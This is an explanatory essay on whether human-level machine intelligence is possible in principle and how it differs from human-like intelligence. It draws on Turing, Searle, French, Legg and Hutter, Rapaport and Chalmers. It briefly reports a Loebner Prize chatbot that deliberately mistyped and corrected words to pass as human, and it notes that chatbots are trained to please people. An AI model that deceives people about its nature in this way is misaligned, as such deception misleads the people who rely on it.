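# Is human-level machine intelligence possible in principle, and must it be human-like?

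## What would it mean for human-level machine intelligence to be possible?

A machine has human-level intelligence if it can do as well as people, by whatever means, across the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Machines already beat people at particular tasks, of which arithmetic is the oldest example, so the dispute is about the whole range. It goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "nothing but reckoning", a kind of adding and subtracting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) recounts. The modern debate starts with the British mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Since then, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that something in logic, physics or the nature of intelligence rules such a machine out, and others have tried to rebut them. Much of the dispute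 is about whether a machine's intelligence would be human-like as well as human-level, since it might be either without the other. Human-like intelligence resembles ours in its mechanisms, way of learning, errors or experience.

### Four kinds of possibility

The word "cannot" covers different kinds of obstacles. *Varieties of Modality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2012) includes these examples: no one can be both a bachelor and married, nothing can travel faster than light, and one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour. A married bachelor is logically impossible, meaning that the idea contains a contradiction, because "bachelor" means "unmarried man". Faster-than-light travel is logically possible, since its description makes sense, but it is physically impossible, meaning that it is incompatible with the laws of nature. The one-hour trip is both logically and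 physically possible, and a spacecraft in low orbit covers the same distance in under a quarter of an hour. The trip is not practically feasible, because nobody has built a plane that fast.

Tractability, the remaining kind, comes from the theory of computing. Take the truth-table test, which checks whether a logical formula comes out true in every possible case. The method is to write down each combination of "true" and "false" for the simple statements in the formula and to check them one by one. Two statements give four rows, and every further statement doubles the number. In principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a person with enough time, paper and pencils could test any formula this way; in practice the method is hopeless beyond a few statements. A computer does not rescue it for long. A hundred statements give about 10³⁰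 rows, and a machine that checked a billion rows a second would need some 40 trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is computable, but only at a cost that grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to pay. (That one method is slow does not make the problem intractable, since a cleverer method may exist. For this problem, whether a method exists that is fast on every formula is a famous open question.)

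A contradiction rules a thing out at every level, but failure at a lower level does not rule it out at the levels above. The fact that nobody has built the fast plane does not show that physics forbids it. An in-principle barrier is an obstacle that no amount of time, money or engineering skill would remove. A supercomputer can finish in minutes what would take a laptop decades, so the laptop's limit is only practical, but a pocket calculator cannot do some of the things a laptop does "even in principle", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010). Intractability is not an in-principle barrier under this definition, because unlimited time would remove it, but a mind that needed 40 trillion years to answer a question would have little practical use.

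Something can also seem possible only because we don't know enough to rule it out. Chemists had to discover that gold has atomic number 79, and nobody could have ruled out 78 by reasoning alone. Yet on the view that the philosopher Saul Kripke made famous, gold could never have had atomic number 78, because anything with that number would be a different substance. So being able to describe an intelligent machine without contradicting ourselves is fairly weak evidence that one could exist. Our failure to imagine how one would work is also weak evidence that one couldn't.

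### What counts as a machine

Turing found the word "machine" hard to define. He wanted to allow every engineering technique, including machines whose own builders could not explain how they worked, but to exclude "men born in the usual manner". These wishes conflict because a person whom biologists had grown from a single skin cell would be a feat of engineering, yet nobody would call that person a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. This looks like a drastic restriction, which he defended using his own mathematical work from 1936.

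The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for an algorithm, or effective method. The method consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it produces its result in a finite number of steps if followed without error; a human could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and doing so requires no insight or ingenuity. Long multiplication meets all four. In 1936 "computer" was still a job title, and Turing wanted an exact model of the rote work that people in that job did.

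Turing's model, the Turing machine, has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states. It can only write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state, and what it does next depends entirely on its current state and the scanned symbol. A table of instructions describes the whole machine. Turing's 1950 paper illustrates such a table with an even simpler device, a wheel with three positions that moves round by one position each second unless someone holds a lever, and that lights a lamp in one position. Six entries, one for each position with the lever on or off, give the wheel's next position, and anyone who has them can predict its movements for ever.

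Turing then showed that a single machine, the universal machine, can do the work of any other if that other machine's table is written on its tape. An ordinary computer running different programs does the same thing, within the limits of its memory. Apart from differences in speed and storage, any digital computer can do the same work as another, so restricting the question to digital computers loses little generality. Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, belonged to the same class, so the use of electricity by both brains and computers is a superficial similarity.

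The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything that a step-by-step procedure can. Nobody can prove it as a theorem, because "step-by-step procedure" is an informal idea. Its main support is that the American logician Alonzo Church independently defined calculability without mentioning machines, and Turing proved that their two definitions pick out the same functions. Emil Post, another logician of the time, still considered the thesis a "working hypothesis" that needed continual checking.

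The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a person can do by following rules, though people often read more into it. It leaves open whether everything a brain does is of that kind. A stronger, physical version, about simulating any finite physical system, needs its own defence. Turing machines also can't calculate everything. There are more real numbers than programs, so no program prints the digits of most real numbers. In 1936, Church and Turing also showed, relying on the thesis, that no algorithm can decide for every formula of standard logic whether it is provable.

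### Minds, functions and programs

If a computer did everything a person can do, would it have a mind? Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by what they do, not by what they are made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with mousetraps and diamonds. Anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap, whereas a diamond has to be made of carbon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an admittedly simplified functionalist account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the wish to be rid of the state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. In humans, some pattern of nerve activity may play that role. On this account, if a state of a silicon device played the same role, the device would be in pain.

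In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed a version of functionalism based on Turing's machines. In his version, mental states are like the states in a machine's table, each tied to inputs, outputs and other states. Believing that it will rain would be a state that leads a creature to take an umbrella if it also wants to stay dry. Most functionalists have since given up this version, because a machine-table state is a state of the whole system and a person has many mental states at the same time, but they kept the idea that what a system is made of does not matter.

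Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation. It differs from functionalism, since one can hold that mental states are functional roles and still doubt that any program could fill them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that one can also believe in thinking computers without being a computationalist, because perhaps some computation is thought and some thought is not computation. Conversely, all thought might be computation even if the computations our artefacts perform never amount to thought.

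Two further labels, weak AI and strong AI, come from the American philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example by making hypotheses precise enough to test. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains human cognition. Searle did not object to weak AI. Later writers changed the meanings of the terms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses weak AI for the claim that machines do or will act intelligently, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses it for a system that merely appears to have a mind's capabilities. The change matters for the question of possibility because a machine could match every human ability, and so reach human level, even if strong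 AI in Searle's sense were false.

### Turing's game and the nine objections

Turing wanted to avoid such disputes over words. He remarked that settling "Can machines think?" by the ordinary use of "think" would take something like a Gallup poll, so he replaced the question with an "imitation game". In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which by exchanging typed messages with them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Typing hides looks and voices, and the questions can cover almost any field. Turing's samples include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. What success at the game would prove is a separate question.

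Turing asked whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well" in the imitation game, regardless of what the computers of 1950 could do. He also forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. That forecast was wrong. At the 2000 Loebner Prize contest, a public competition based on the game, interrogators identified the machines every time, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The result showed what was feasible at that date and did not answer his question about imaginable computers.

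Turing then took up nine objections:

1. The theological objection: thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God has given to people and not to machines.
2. "Heads in the sand": thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope that they cannot exist.
3. The mathematical objection: theorems by Kurt Gödel, Turing and others limit what any such machine can do, and the human intellect has no such limits.
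4. The argument from consciousness: a machine that writes a sonnet without feeling anything is not the equal of a brain.
5. Arguments from various disabilities: a machine will never be kind, have a sense of humour, fall in love, learn from experience, and so on.
6. Lady Lovelace's objection, from Ada Lovelace's memoir on Babbage's engine: a computer originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to do.
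7. Continuity in the nervous system: nerves vary smoothly and digital computers move in jumps, so the computer cannot mimic the nerves.
8. Informality of behaviour: no set of rules covers what a person should do in every circumstance, so people are not machines.
9. Extra-sensory perception: telepathy would give a human player an advantage that no computer could have.

Some of the objections on Turing's list have held up better than others. Turing thought the evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, which few scientists would say now. He thought the "heads in the sand" objection, that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, called for consolation more than refutation. The mathematical objection, the argument from consciousness and Lovelace's objection all still have defenders.

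### The form of an impossibility argument

Turing summed up the arguments from disabilities in a formula: "you will never be able to make one to do X". Spelled out, nearly every argument against human-level machine intelligence looks like this:

- Human intelligence requires X.
- No machine can have X.
- So no machine can have human intelligence.

The argument is valid, so a critic must reject a premise or dispute how its terms are used. The critic can deny that human intelligence requires X, perhaps because people do not have X either. Turing replied this way to the mathematical objection. He wrote that its supporters had shown that every particular machine has limits but had only asserted, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has none.

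Another response is to deny that X is beyond machines. Evidence about existing machines can show only that machines cannot do X in practice, not that they cannot do it in principle. Turing suspected that most claims about what machines cannot do were hasty generalisations from the thousands of machines a person has seen, all of them ugly, inflexible and good for one narrow purpose. He compared this to the way most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

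The third reply is that we can grant both premises in one sense, but "human intelligence" changes meaning during the argument. Perhaps X belongs only to human-like intelligence. For example, Turing's list of alleged machine disabilities includes enjoying strawberries and cream. If no machine could ever enjoy them, no machine could be quite like us, and, as Turing conceded, friendship between people and machines might be harder. But we could not infer from this whether a machine could do physics or run a company. Anyone who uses this reply has to show that the ability in question does not require X, and for some values of X, such as understanding or consciousness, that is what is in dispute.

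X itself can also change meaning between the premises, as Turing found in the argument from informality. People have no complete set of "rules of conduct", by which he meant precepts such as stopping at a red light. But "laws of behaviour", the laws of nature that govern their bodies, might still describe them completely, and only laws of this second kind would make them machines.

### Written rules and learned ones

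Many objections to human-level machine intelligence date from a time when programming meant writing the rules down. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, was built this way. Its makers interviewed expert doctors and turned what they heard into rules for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood, roughly of the form "if the bacterium has this shape and takes this stain, it is probably one of these". MYCIN came close to expert level within that speciality, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but it could do nothing outside it.

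A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is built differently. It is a neural network, in effect an enormous formula containing billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers give the network a large amount of text, and it repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, a training algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly so that the pieces that actually came next would have received a higher probability. Further training usually teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. To write an answer, the finished model predicts one piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. People write the training procedure by hand, but whatever the model can do with sonnets or blood infections is stored in the numbers, not in rules that someone wrote.

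Turing had a similar idea, but with a teacher and a pupil instead of a mass of text. He estimated that sixty programmers might write a program for the imitation game by hand in fifty years, if they threw nothing away, but he thought it more promising to build a "child machine" and educate it. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside. He also addressed the apparent paradox that a machine can never really learn because its rules are fixed. He answered that learning changes only humbler, more temporary rules, while the rules that govern the learning stay fixed, and he compared these to the Constitution of the United States. An LLM fits that description. It is still entirely a computer program, so a theorem about what no Turing machine can compute applies to it as much as to MYCIN, but an objection to writing down rules may apply only to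 MYCIN.

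## How does human-level intelligence differ from human-like intelligence?

"Human-level" describes what a machine can do, and "human-like" describes how it does it. Both terms have several meanings, and a machine could be human-level in one sense but fall far short in another.

### Which humans, and at what price?

The "human" in "human-level" could be an average adult, an expert or humanity as a whole. An average adult cannot repair a heart valve, and only a tiny fraction of people can do original research in quantum physics, so a machine could match the average adult and be useless in a laboratory. A machine that matched the best surgeon at surgery and the best physicist at physics would already have a range that no single person has. Humanity as a whole is a harder standard still, because people working together achieve things that no expert achieves alone. For machines, though, the last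 two standards may lie closer together. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), points out that we have no easy way to transfer one person's skills to another, whereas a single AI system could, at least in theory, combine the skills of many. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad and flexible cognitive ability.)

Whether a machine counts as human-level can also depend on its price. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asks whether a machine that reproduced a person's behaviour for ten billion dollars a year would be human-level. It would be in one common sense, which considers only ability, but not in another, because it would be too expensive to replace anyone. The second sense is the useful one for thinking about jobs, but only the first bears on whether human-level intelligence is possible in principle, since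 a high price does not make something impossible.

Surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 used a demanding version of the second sense, "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them.

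AI Impacts describes a hypothetical case that makes it awkward to define "as good as a human" by what customers prefer. In it, machines put every hairdresser out of business by selling slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. If those machines are not human-level, then machines could replace all of us without ever becoming human-level. But if customers' preference is enough, plenty of existing machines already qualify. For example, a company will pay more for some microscopes than for a person, although nobody thinks a microscope is intelligent.

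Whichever standard one picks, a machine is unlikely to reach it in every skill at the same time. Katja Grace, in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015), noted that if a machine's skills develop at different rates, then by the time the last of them reaches human level, others will be well past it. Her example was arithmetic, at which any human-level machine of 2015 would have been far better than us. Our World in Data, a research publication, also expects the first human-level AI to be superhuman in many ways. "Human-level" in this sense means at least as good as a human at every skill, and a machine that only just reached that level would not seem much like a person.

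### Kinds of likeness

A machine can resemble people in its outward behaviour, its errors, its way of learning, its mechanism or its experience. A sample exchange in Turing's 1950 paper illustrates the first two. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and after about thirty seconds the player answers 105,621, although the correct answer is 105,721. A computer that replied like this would resemble a person in its slowness and its mistake, but it would be worse at arithmetic than an ordinary computer. By contrast, Our World in Data describes an image generator that can produce a photorealistic horse in seconds, which no person can do, but makes mistakes no person would.

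Language models learn by predicting each next word in a library's worth of text, which is not how children learn to talk. Engineers train neural networks by back-propagation, a method that works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each adjustable number contributed to it. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) reports that there is still no convincing evidence that networks of biological neurons learn this way, though some models of the brain may approximate it. Researchers in developmental robotics do aim for likeness in learning, and build robots that go through stages of development modelled on those of humans and other animals.

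The mechanisms behind intelligence differ even among animals. Birds have no neocortex, the folded outer layer that does much of the complex processing in our brains, yet crows solve problems using sticks as tools. Other regions of the bird's brain do the equivalent work, according to an article in the magazine Asterisk. An octopus has a cluster of neurons in each arm. A machine could resemble us in experience only if it could be conscious, which is a separate dispute.

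### Level and likeness combined

Since a machine might have either property without the other, there are four combinations:

| | Human-like | Not human-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-level** | A brain emulation, meaning a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour | A machine that does every cognitive task people can do, by methods no brain uses |
| **Below human level** | The General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s that imitated the steps people take in solving problems | A chess computer |

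The examples in the upper row are hypothetical. Those in the lower row are real, and the chess computer is there because it can do nothing but play chess, although it beats everyone at it. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who made the General Problem Solver, wanted more than correct solutions from it, so they compared the order and timing of its steps with those of people working on the same problems. As far as they could tell, its mechanism resembled ours, but it could solve only a narrow range of problems.

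Other programs have seemed human but had little intelligence. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford describe a winner of the Loebner Prize that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at the speed of a human typist. This helped it pass for a person without making it any more intelligent.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about the upper right-hand cell. Anyone who believes that human abilities require a human body, human understanding or a human upbringing must think this cell will always be empty, because a machine without that feature would also lack some of the abilities.

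### From the imitation game to the seagull test

Turing recognised that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". Such a machine could fail his imitation game, just as a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic. Turing called this objection to the game "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble us if somebody does build a machine that plays well. On this view, success in the game is evidence of thinking, but failure isn't evidence for or against it.

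A standard textbook scheme sorts the aims of AI research by whether researchers want to reproduce thought or behaviour, and by whether they measure success against people or against rationality, which means roughly doing the right thing given what one knows. Turing's game belongs to *acting humanly*, and the General Problem Solver to *thinking humanly*. *Thinking rationally* is the project of logicians since Aristotle, who tried to codify correct inference. *Acting rationally* means choosing whatever has the best expected outcome, with or without inference. Pulling one's hand off a hot stove, for example, is rational but involves no reasoning. Acting rationally has been the dominant aim for most of the field's history, and its definition does not refer to people. But the scheme does not measure level of intelligence. A very simple program can act rationally in a very simple world, and no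 machine or person can always find the best action in a complex one, because the computation would take too long.

The best-known argument for distinguishing human-level from human-like intelligence is an analogy with flight. Hayes and Ford point out that early builders of flying machines attached beaks to them and tried to make the wings flap, which was reasonable when birds were the only example and nobody knew which of their features mattered. Engineers made progress when they stopped copying birds. The Wright brothers separated the problems of lift, power-to-weight ratio and control, and solved them one at a time with box kites and launch catapults. The resulting theory later helped explain the wings of gulls. Hayes and Ford think a science of intelligence could develop in the same way, with general principles that apply to both brains and computers.

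The comparison with flight shows that one can achieve a natural ability by unnatural means, but not quite that one can achieve all of it. Hayes and Ford doubt that an aeroplane will ever land on a branch or scoop a swimming fish out of the sea. Aircraft fly much faster and higher than birds, but they are not "bird-level" at everything birds do in the air. An opponent could therefore accept everything aviation has achieved and still maintain that a machine will never have some human abilities unless it is human-like. The comparison also depends on knowing what counts as flying, and people agree much less about what counts as intelligence.

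In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French used the flight comparison to criticize Turing's game. He imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there fail to define flight, because pebbles can also move through the air and balloons can also stay up. Instead, they track a seagull on one radar screen and an inventor's machine on another, and they count the machine as flying if they can never tell the two apart. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail this test, but so do jets, helicopters, bats and hummingbirds. The test identifies only flight like a seagull's, and French thinks Turing's test likewise identifies only intelligence like a human's.

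His evidence is a kind of question he calls subcognitive, because the answer depends on associations below the level of conscious thought. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could measure such effects in a group of volunteers the day before the game, then see which player's results came closer to theirs. If that seems unfair, she can instead ask the players to rate things out of ten, such as "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. Most of us find the first dreadful and the second rather sweet, since "Flugly" calls up "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". She could also ask them to rate dry leaves as a hiding place. No dictionary definition of leaves mentions hiding, but anyone who played in autumn leaves as a child will understand the connection.

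French argues that no rule could exclude these questions, because ordinary questions about jokes, poems and analogies draw on the same associations. Our bodies also shape these associations. Someone with eyes on their knees could be as intelligent as anyone, but would think differently about trousers and crowded hallways, and enough questions would expose the difference. In his view, only a machine that had experienced the world as we have could pass the test. A decade later, he still called the test "too hard and too anthropocentric" (French, 2000). He thought the layer of associations need not be ours, but he did not think intelligence could do without one.

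French is convincing about what the game measures, but less so when he claims that only human experience could supply the associations. He considers only machines that live a human life or have the associations entered one by one by programmers. Human writing is full of traces of these associations, and a network trained on enough of it might learn many of them without living a human life. His examples also matter for human-level intelligence, because judging names for cereals is a cognitive task that people can do, and some are paid for it. A machine that could not do it would not match us across the whole range. But a consultant from abroad can learn which names will sound ugly to Americans without hearing them that way herself, so the task requires knowing about human associations but not having them.

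### Anthropocentric bias

Testers who assume that the human way of doing something is the only way may mistake a difference from humans for a lack of ability. This is a form of anthropocentric bias, and it has a long history in animal research. Gibbons once seemed unable to use tools because they ignored the ones that experimenters laid on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are suited to swinging rather than picking things up off a flat surface. When researchers hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily. Elephants at first failed to recognise themselves in mirrors because the mirrors were too small.

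Asterisk draws a parallel with language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, often failed at mathematical word problems, but it could solve many of them if the user added "Let's think step by step". The model can record intermediate steps only in its output, and the added sentence led it to write them there. A tester who asked only for the answer would have underestimated the model's ability.

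Bias can also lead testers to overestimate an ability. Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Germany, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof by reading his questioners' faces and posture, though his owner sincerely believed that he could calculate. We can make the same mistake with chatbots, because their makers train them to please us and they communicate in our language. A tester therefore has to give the machine a fair chance to show an ability and rule out simpler explanations of its success.

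A subtler bias affects the choice of tests. François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, observes that intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform and recognise, since nobody would bother to set people impossible ones. This restriction is harmless when measuring human-level ability, but it leaves a serious gap when measuring intelligence in general.

### Three measures of intelligence

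The most ambitious attempt to leave people out of the definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They had collected some seventy informal definitions of intelligence, and they tried to capture the common idea that an intelligent agent does well in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game that pays out points. Their formula for the intelligence of an agent π is:

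Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ that a computer could simulate

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment μ, capped so that the sum stays finite. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of complexity.

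To illustrate the formula, suppose there are only two environments, the first with a complexity of 1 bit and the second with a complexity of 2 bits, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/4. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Agent B's is 0.5 in the first and 1.0 in the second.

- Agent A: (1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.2) = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5
- Agent B: (1/2 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 1.0) = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5

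The two agents are equally intelligent by this measure, even though A does well where B does poorly and can do almost nothing where B is perfect. If A were a person and B a machine, the machine would match the person's score but would not be human-level, because it would do worse than the person in the first environment. A single total therefore cannot show that a machine matches us across the range of environments.

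The total also depends on the choice of programming language, or more exactly of the universal Turing machine that runs it, because this changes the length of the shortest program. For any two such machines, the difference in length never exceeds some fixed number of bits. That is good enough for many mathematical purposes, but here a single bit can matter. If another machine gave the first environment a complexity of 2 bits and the second 1 bit, A would score 0.325 and B 0.625 instead of tying. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists this dependence as one of two problems with the measure. The other is its bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. An environment of exactly 100 bits has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

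No one can calculate a real agent's score either, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure "only a theoretical definition" for this reason, and then approximates it. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which no computer could run exactly. So the formula defines intelligence precisely without reference to people, but we cannot use it to find where people are on the scale.

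Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, measures AI systems against people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that the framework separates depth (how well a system performs a task) from breadth (how general its abilities are). The grades for depth compare a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. This removes much of the vagueness about which humans "human-level" refers to. The framework grades what a system can do and ignores how it does it, so the grades don't measure how human-like the system is.

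Hendrycks and colleagues use a different human standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They count an AI as AGI if it at least matches a well-educated adult in its range of mental skills and its proficiency in them. They choose which abilities to test using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century by factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory places a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than eighty narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities, including smell, touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues use ten domains suited to a digital system without a body, so a machine could meet their definition without being able to do physical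 tasks such as tying a shoelace.

Hendrycks and colleagues' method also assumes that a classification of human abilities suits machines. Factor analysis shows which abilities go together in people, but they may not go together in a machine. Somebody who has learned enough law to pass an examination can normally also remember last week's conversation, so examiners do not test for this in people, but they have to in machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the "jagged" profile of the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, which were strong on knowledge and very weak at storing long-term memories. Because the definition requires parity across the whole profile, strength in one domain could not make up for weakness in another, whereas it can in Legg and Hutter's sum. The same paper points out that although the psychological theory is independent of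 AI, researchers still have to choose how to adapt the tests and how much weight to give each one, and should explain how they chose.

### Are people general intelligences?

Yampolskiy rejects the common assumption that human intelligence is general. He defines an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, and he argues that people cannot. Software can already estimate a person's age, sex and smoking status from a photograph of the retina, and can recover passwords from the sound of typing. Yampolskiy thinks no unaided human could learn to do such things efficiently.

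He borrows further examples from Chollet and from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point next. LeCun imagines cutting a baby's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserting a device that rearranges the fibres in a random but fixed order. No information would be lost, yet LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as the rest of us, because the visual cortex relies on local connections that suit the normal arrangement. Nobody has done the experiment, but the point is plausible, since evolution fitted our brains to particular kinds of problems. Chollet adds that we should expect some specialisation of this kind, because under the no-free-lunch theorem no method beats any other when averaged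 over all possible problems.

None of this counts against human-level machine intelligence. To match people, a machine needs to cover the tasks people can do, however many other tasks there are. If anything, the narrower human ability is, the less a machine has to do to match it. LeCun says that there is no such thing as AGI, but also that "there may be such a thing as human-level AI." Yampolskiy likewise places human-level AI at or below AGI in ability, and he equates AGI with superintelligence. He also defines "general" very strictly. A machine is not general if a specialised program can learn even one thing that it cannot, however much else it can learn.

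The word "unaided" matters because, as Dietrich and colleagues observe, people almost never think without help. They write lists, use telephones and ask colleagues. With the right software, a person can tell from someone's retina whether they smoke. If that counts as a human ability, a human-level machine has to match people working with their machines, and the standard will rise every time someone invents a better tool.

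### Copying people or complementing them

If people do their best thinking with help, perhaps AI should help them think instead of replacing them. Hayes and Ford note that humans are already plentiful, and they would prefer machines that amplify our thinking as hydraulic power amplifies our muscles. They think many programs are valuable because they are unlike us, and they write that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless." Dietrich and colleagues agree that the aim should be to make the combination of human and other intelligence as capable as possible. They report a similar argument from the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who in 2022 urged researchers to exceed human intelligence in chosen areas instead of duplicating it.

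Dietrich and colleagues also make a moral argument against building a machine with a human-like psychology. It could suffer and would probably fear death. Building one for the challenge would be like having a baby out of boredom, and building one to do our work would be making a slave. They also reject building one to learn how minds work, because they think nobody can replicate something as complex as a mind without first understanding it, so the replica would teach us nothing. That last claim is open to doubt, since engineers do not fully understand the language models they train, and Turing likewise expected the teacher of his child machine to know little about its workings.

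These arguments are about what people ought to build. They don't show that a human-like machine is impossible, and the moral argument would have little point if it were impossible. The moral argument also concerns human-like machines rather than human-level ones, so it might not apply to a machine that matched our abilities without having a psychology like ours. Dietrich and colleagues admit that nobody knows how human-like a general intelligence has to be. Their own proposal requires some likeness, because they want AI systems to be colleagues. A good colleague must recognise when a problem is beyond it, know whom to ask, understand other people's strengths and weaknesses, and want to be part of the team.

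## What are the arguments that it is possible?

The best proof that human-level machine intelligence is possible would be an undisputed example. Without one, people who think it is possible argue from failed attempts to rule it out, and from the brain, physics, evolution and the mathematics of neural networks. Some of these arguments show at most that it is logically possible, and some leave open whether the machine would be like us.

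### No accepted proof against it

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), wrote the "yes" side of a planned debate book, with Selmer Bringsjord to take the "no" side. Rapaport treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable, where cognition includes reasoning, perceiving, learning and using language. His argument runs roughly as follows:

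1. AI must fall short of human cognition only if some essential aspect of cognition is not computable.
2. Only a logical or mathematical proof can show that something is not computable.
3. Nobody has produced a generally accepted proof of this kind about cognition.
4. So there is no known logical reason to think that AI cannot match human cognition.

His standard for an accepted proof is Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem, which showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will halt or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, we could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program would halt when given its own text, and then does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs for ever if H predicts that it will halt, and halts if H predicts that it will run for ever, so H is wrong either way.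 Mathematicians accept this proof, but most logicians reject the best-known attempt to prove something similar about the mind, which uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

Rapaport's argument depends mostly on the lack of an accepted proof of impossibility, which is weaker evidence than it may seem. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a general method of deciding whether a formula of logic is provable, and in 1935 nobody had proved that such a method was impossible. A year later, Church and Turing proved that it was. Rapaport accepts that an impossibility proof about cognition could still turn up.

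He also says that "cognition" is an informal notion, and that nobody can prove mathematically that an informal notion is or isn't computable. But if no such proof could exist, our failure to find a proof that cognition isn't computable is hardly evidence that it is. He avoids this problem by considering cognition piece by piece. An opponent has to define some piece precisely enough to prove that it isn't computable, while a supporter has to write a program that does it. So far there are many programs and no accepted proofs, which is decent inductive evidence and supports his optimism better than the numbered argument does. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), Rapaport still sees no scientific reason, as opposed to a practical one, why AI cannot succeed, with conscious experience as a possible exception. He does not think it has fully succeeded yet.

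Because Rapaport sets physical limits aside, his argument concerns logical possibility. He argues only for human-level intelligence, as his reply to the AI researcher Aaron Sloman shows. Sloman doubts that digital computers can reproduce the spatial insight behind ancient geometry. Sloman asks us to imagine slicing one corner off a solid with flat faces and work out how the numbers of corners, edges and faces change. For a cube, most people can picture a small triangle where the corner was, which means two more corners, three more edges and one more face. Rapaport answers that a computer need not picture anything if some computable method gives the same results.

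### The emulation argument

We already know of one thing with human-level intelligence, the human brain, so perhaps we could copy it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), puts the argument like this, using "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average person's:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine (before long).
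3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI (before long).

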